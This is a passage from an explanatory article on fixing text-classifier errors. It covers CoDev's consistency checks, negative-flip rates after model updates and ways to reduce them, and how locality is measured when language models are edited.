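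If the user confirms that (0, 0, 1) should score 0, the global weights become (0, 2, 0). The two models now agree on every text in the concept, since both give (a, a, b) a score of 2a. Khani and Ribeiro prove a limit on how many such labels a user must add once the local model is right. The limit depends on the number of directions of variation that appear in the original data but not in the concept's examples, which is one in this case. The proof covers linear models trained on examples without errors, so it doesn't guarantee the same limit for a neural network.

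The last correction also lowers the score of (1, 0, 0), which lies outside the concept, from 2/3 to 0. This may be harmless, or it may break another user's concept. After each new concept, CoDev therefore reruns the loop for every earlier one and collects labels only where a new disagreement has appeared. It treats the original data the same way, with the original classifier as the local model. When two users want different labels for the same sentence, CoDev can reveal the conflict but can't resolve it.

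### Comparing CoDev with AdaTest

In AdaTest, an earlier tool by Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg, GPT-3 also proposes test sentences and a person labels them. AdaTest searches for failures of one model and has no local models and no check between concepts. Its developers had used it on a RoBERTa classifier for duplicate questions until new failures became hard to find. Khani and Ribeiro started CoDev from the same data and quickly found about five further types of error in each of six concepts. For example, the classifier had learned that adding a modifier changes a question's meaning, so it treated "Is he an artist?" and "Is he an artist among other people?" as different questions.

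To measure interference, they trained one classifier on an original concept and another on that concept plus a new one. They then labelled 50 question pairs from the original concept on which the two classifiers disagreed.

| Original concept, then new concept | Tool | Broken by the new concept | Fixed by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated opposites mean the same; modifiers change a question | CoDev | 7 | 5 |
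| | AdaTest | 24 | 2 |
| Synonyms mean the same; "less X" means "more" of its opposite | CoDev | 9 | 20 |
| | AdaTest | 18 | 18 |

CoDev's data did less harm in both cases, but the counts are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers excluded pairs that were invalid, outside the concept or unclear, including 38 of the 50 in the first row. They also sampled only from disagreements, so the table doesn't show how many predictions changed overall. CoDev also had more labels to learn from, because it started with AdaTest's examples and added to them.

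A simulated experiment with product reviews shows more clearly how a narrow test can mislead. The concept covered reviews that mention "battery life" or "my skin". In the ten starting examples, every battery review was positive and every skin review was negative. A more accurate classifier stood in for the user and labelled 50 more examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Reviews that fit the biased pattern | All battery and skin reviews |
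|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.7 | 82.6 |
| More reviews from the biased sample | 98.6 | 80.7 |
| CoDev | 94.9 | 94.5 |

A developer who collected and tested only reviews like the starting ones would have seen a 12-point gain while accuracy on the full concept fell. CoDev avoided this mainly because it had a source of examples outside the biased sample. GPT-3 could write the favourable skin reviews and critical battery reviews that the sample lacked.

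Choosing reviews by disagreement helped little when a varied pool of reviews was already available. Khani and Ribeiro taught a sentiment classifier about four Amazon product categories using reviews chosen from such a pool. Average accuracy was 88.2% when they chose by disagreement, 87.9% when they chose the reviews the classifier was least certain about, and 87.6% when they chose at random.

### Negative flips

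Software developers rerun old tests after each change to see whether something that used to work has stopped working. They call this regression testing. For classifiers, the equivalent is to compare the old and new models' predictions text by text. A negative flip is a text that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate over N labelled examples as

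NFR = (1/N) Σᵢ 1(old prediction right and new prediction wrong)

The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate (errors corrected) minus the negative flip rate (new errors introduced), so neither rate can be determined from accuracy alone. If the old model classified 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly and the new one classifies 915 correctly, the update may have corrected 15 errors and introduced none, or corrected 65 and introduced 50.

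Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, measured flips when developers replace one encoder with another. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, measured flips when developers add labelled texts, which is closer to how people correct errors. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is the gain in accuracy plus the negative flip rate.

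| Task and change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, same BERT with a new random seed | 91.2 | 91.6 | 1.95 | 2.41 |
| SST-2, larger BERT | 91.2 | 92.9 | 1.72 | 3.44 |
| Duplicate questions, larger BERT | 90.8 | 91.1 | 2.82 | 3.17 |
| AG News, 180 texts added, trained afresh | 85.0 | 88.0 | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| AG News, 180 texts added, training continued | 85.0 | 88.3 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

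On a duplicate-question task with about 40,000 question pairs, the larger model got roughly 140 more pairs right overall than the smaller one, but it got more than 1,100 wrong that the smaller one had right.

In the first row, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the examples, broke about 2% of predictions. If a developer retrains a classifier from the start with twenty new reviews, many of the changed predictions may therefore have nothing to do with those reviews. To isolate the effect of the fix, the developer would have to compare the new classifier with several retrained on the old data.

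The negative flip rate cannot exceed the new model's error rate, so it is hard to compare between models with different accuracy. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also reports the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips. For the larger BERT on SST-2, this share is about a quarter.

Flips can also be concentrated in one kind of sentence. Xie and colleagues ran behavioural tests for duplicate questions on the smaller and larger BERT. On one test about active and passive sentences, the smaller model failed 0.1% of cases and the larger one newly failed 90%. Models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases in a test, so the loss would barely change the score on an ordinary test set with only a few such sentences.

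### Reducing flips, and what that can undo

Xie and colleagues reduced negative flips by penalising the new model when its probabilities differed from the old model's on texts where the new model was making a negative flip. For the larger BERT, this cut the negative flip rate by 36% on average over seven tasks, and on SST-2 it lowered the rate without reducing accuracy.

Schumann and colleagues continued training from the old weights and then moved the result part of the way back:

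θ = α θ_old + (1 − α) θ_new

On AG News, this lowered negative flips to 1.5% with accuracy still at 88.0%. On a set of banking questions, negative flips fell from 3.0% to 0.8%, and accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.5%. The method needs no further training, so a developer can try several values of α. It didn't help when the update added a fourth topic to an AG News classifier trained on three. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) suggests a possible reason, based on image classification. Adding classes there narrows the margins between them, so even confident correct predictions can flip.

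Moving back towards the old weights can also undo the correction that prompted the update. In the four-review example, training raised the score for "not bad" from −2.6 to +0.2. Moving a tenth of the way back lowers it to −0.08, which is wrong again, while "bad plot" remains wrong at +0.06. Overall accuracy can stay stable even when this happens, so the developer has to retest the original error.

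Large language models also show negative flips when they are updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 but missed 365 of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. Those 365 questions are 29% of the ones Qwen2.5 got right and 12% of all 3,000; the 12% is comparable with the table above. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and Qwen2.5 was right only 41.5% of the time, so some of its correct answers were probably guesses. On school mathematics problems, which Qwen2.5 answered correctly far more often, Qwen3 missed only 31 of the 1,196 that Qwen2.5 had got right.

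Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that would identify flips without labels. On MMLU-Pro, among questions the old model had answered correctly, ranking by the new model's low confidence placed a flip above a non-flip 82% to 85% of the time. Across all questions, this fell to 59% to 63%, where 50% is chance. Without labels, a developer doesn't know which answers used to be right, and low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong. No other signal worked best across tasks and updates.

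### Model editing and its locality score

Model editing changes a small part of a language model's weights directly, usually to replace one fact. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, many methods choose the change Δ to a table of weights W by minimising

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

Here kᵢ is the input vector to W when the model processes a fact to be changed, and mᵢ is the output that would produce the new answer. The kⱼ come from a sample of other facts. The second sum is zero if the edit leaves the outputs for that sample unchanged, and λ sets the weight of this sum. The formula defines the edit's scope through examples, so it protects other facts only to the extent that they resemble the sample.

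The locality score measures whether the edit stayed within its scope. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits models' moral judgements, gives the usual definition:

locality = E[ 1(f_edited(x′) = f_original(x′)) ], averaged over unrelated inputs x′

For a text classifier, locality is the share of unrelated texts whose predicted class stays the same after a correction, and measuring it requires no labels. Every negative flip is a changed prediction, so if locality is 98% on a set of texts, the negative flip rate on that set is at most 2%.

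Benchmarks for language models often use a more lenient score. Suppose an edit changes a person's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The model is then tested on where someone else at Illinois works, and that fact counts as preserved if the model still gives Illinois a higher probability than Massachusetts. The score doesn't detect changes that don't reverse this order.

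Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with a standard method. The lenient score fell only from 89.3% to 87.7%, but the model's most likely next word or word fragment stayed the same for just 76.8% of the unrelated questions. On a second dataset, a score based on reference answers rose from 38.5% to 43.4%, while the most likely next word or fragment stayed the same for only 43.6% of the unrelated questions. A changed first word isn't always damage, since "MIT" and "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" are the same answer. Still, the usual scores barely changed when the researchers weakened the protection a hundredfold, so they can't show whether an edit is well contained.

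### Which unrelated inputs to test

Even a strict score can miss damage if the sample is small or includes too few of the inputs that the fix affects. Suppose a fix for "never dull" breaks 30% of the other reviews that contain "dull", and 0.5% of all reviews contain that word. The fix then breaks 0.15% of all reviews, and a random sample of 100 has an 86% chance of including no broken reviews. A sample of 100 reviews that all contain "dull" would include about 30 broken ones.

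Researchers working on model editing have found such gaps in their own benchmarks. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) reports that just mentioning the subject of an edit can drastically change what a model writes next, and that the standard benchmark misses this because its questions don't mention the subject. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), researchers edited a model to give English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited model also confidently continued "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". The edit had tied her name to "English" regardless of the negation, much as fine-tuning tied "bomb" to praise.

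Testing related texts isn't enough either, because a fix can flip predictions on texts with no visible connection to it. In one case, correcting an answer about research methods changed a prediction about losing weight. Some newer tests cover both kinds of text. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) supplements the standard score by comparing the model's output probabilities before and after an edit. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests edited models on contexts that call for the same words as the edit, on random contexts and on general benchmarks. It also applies 100 edits in a row without restoring the original weights, and rechecks the earlier edits along the way.
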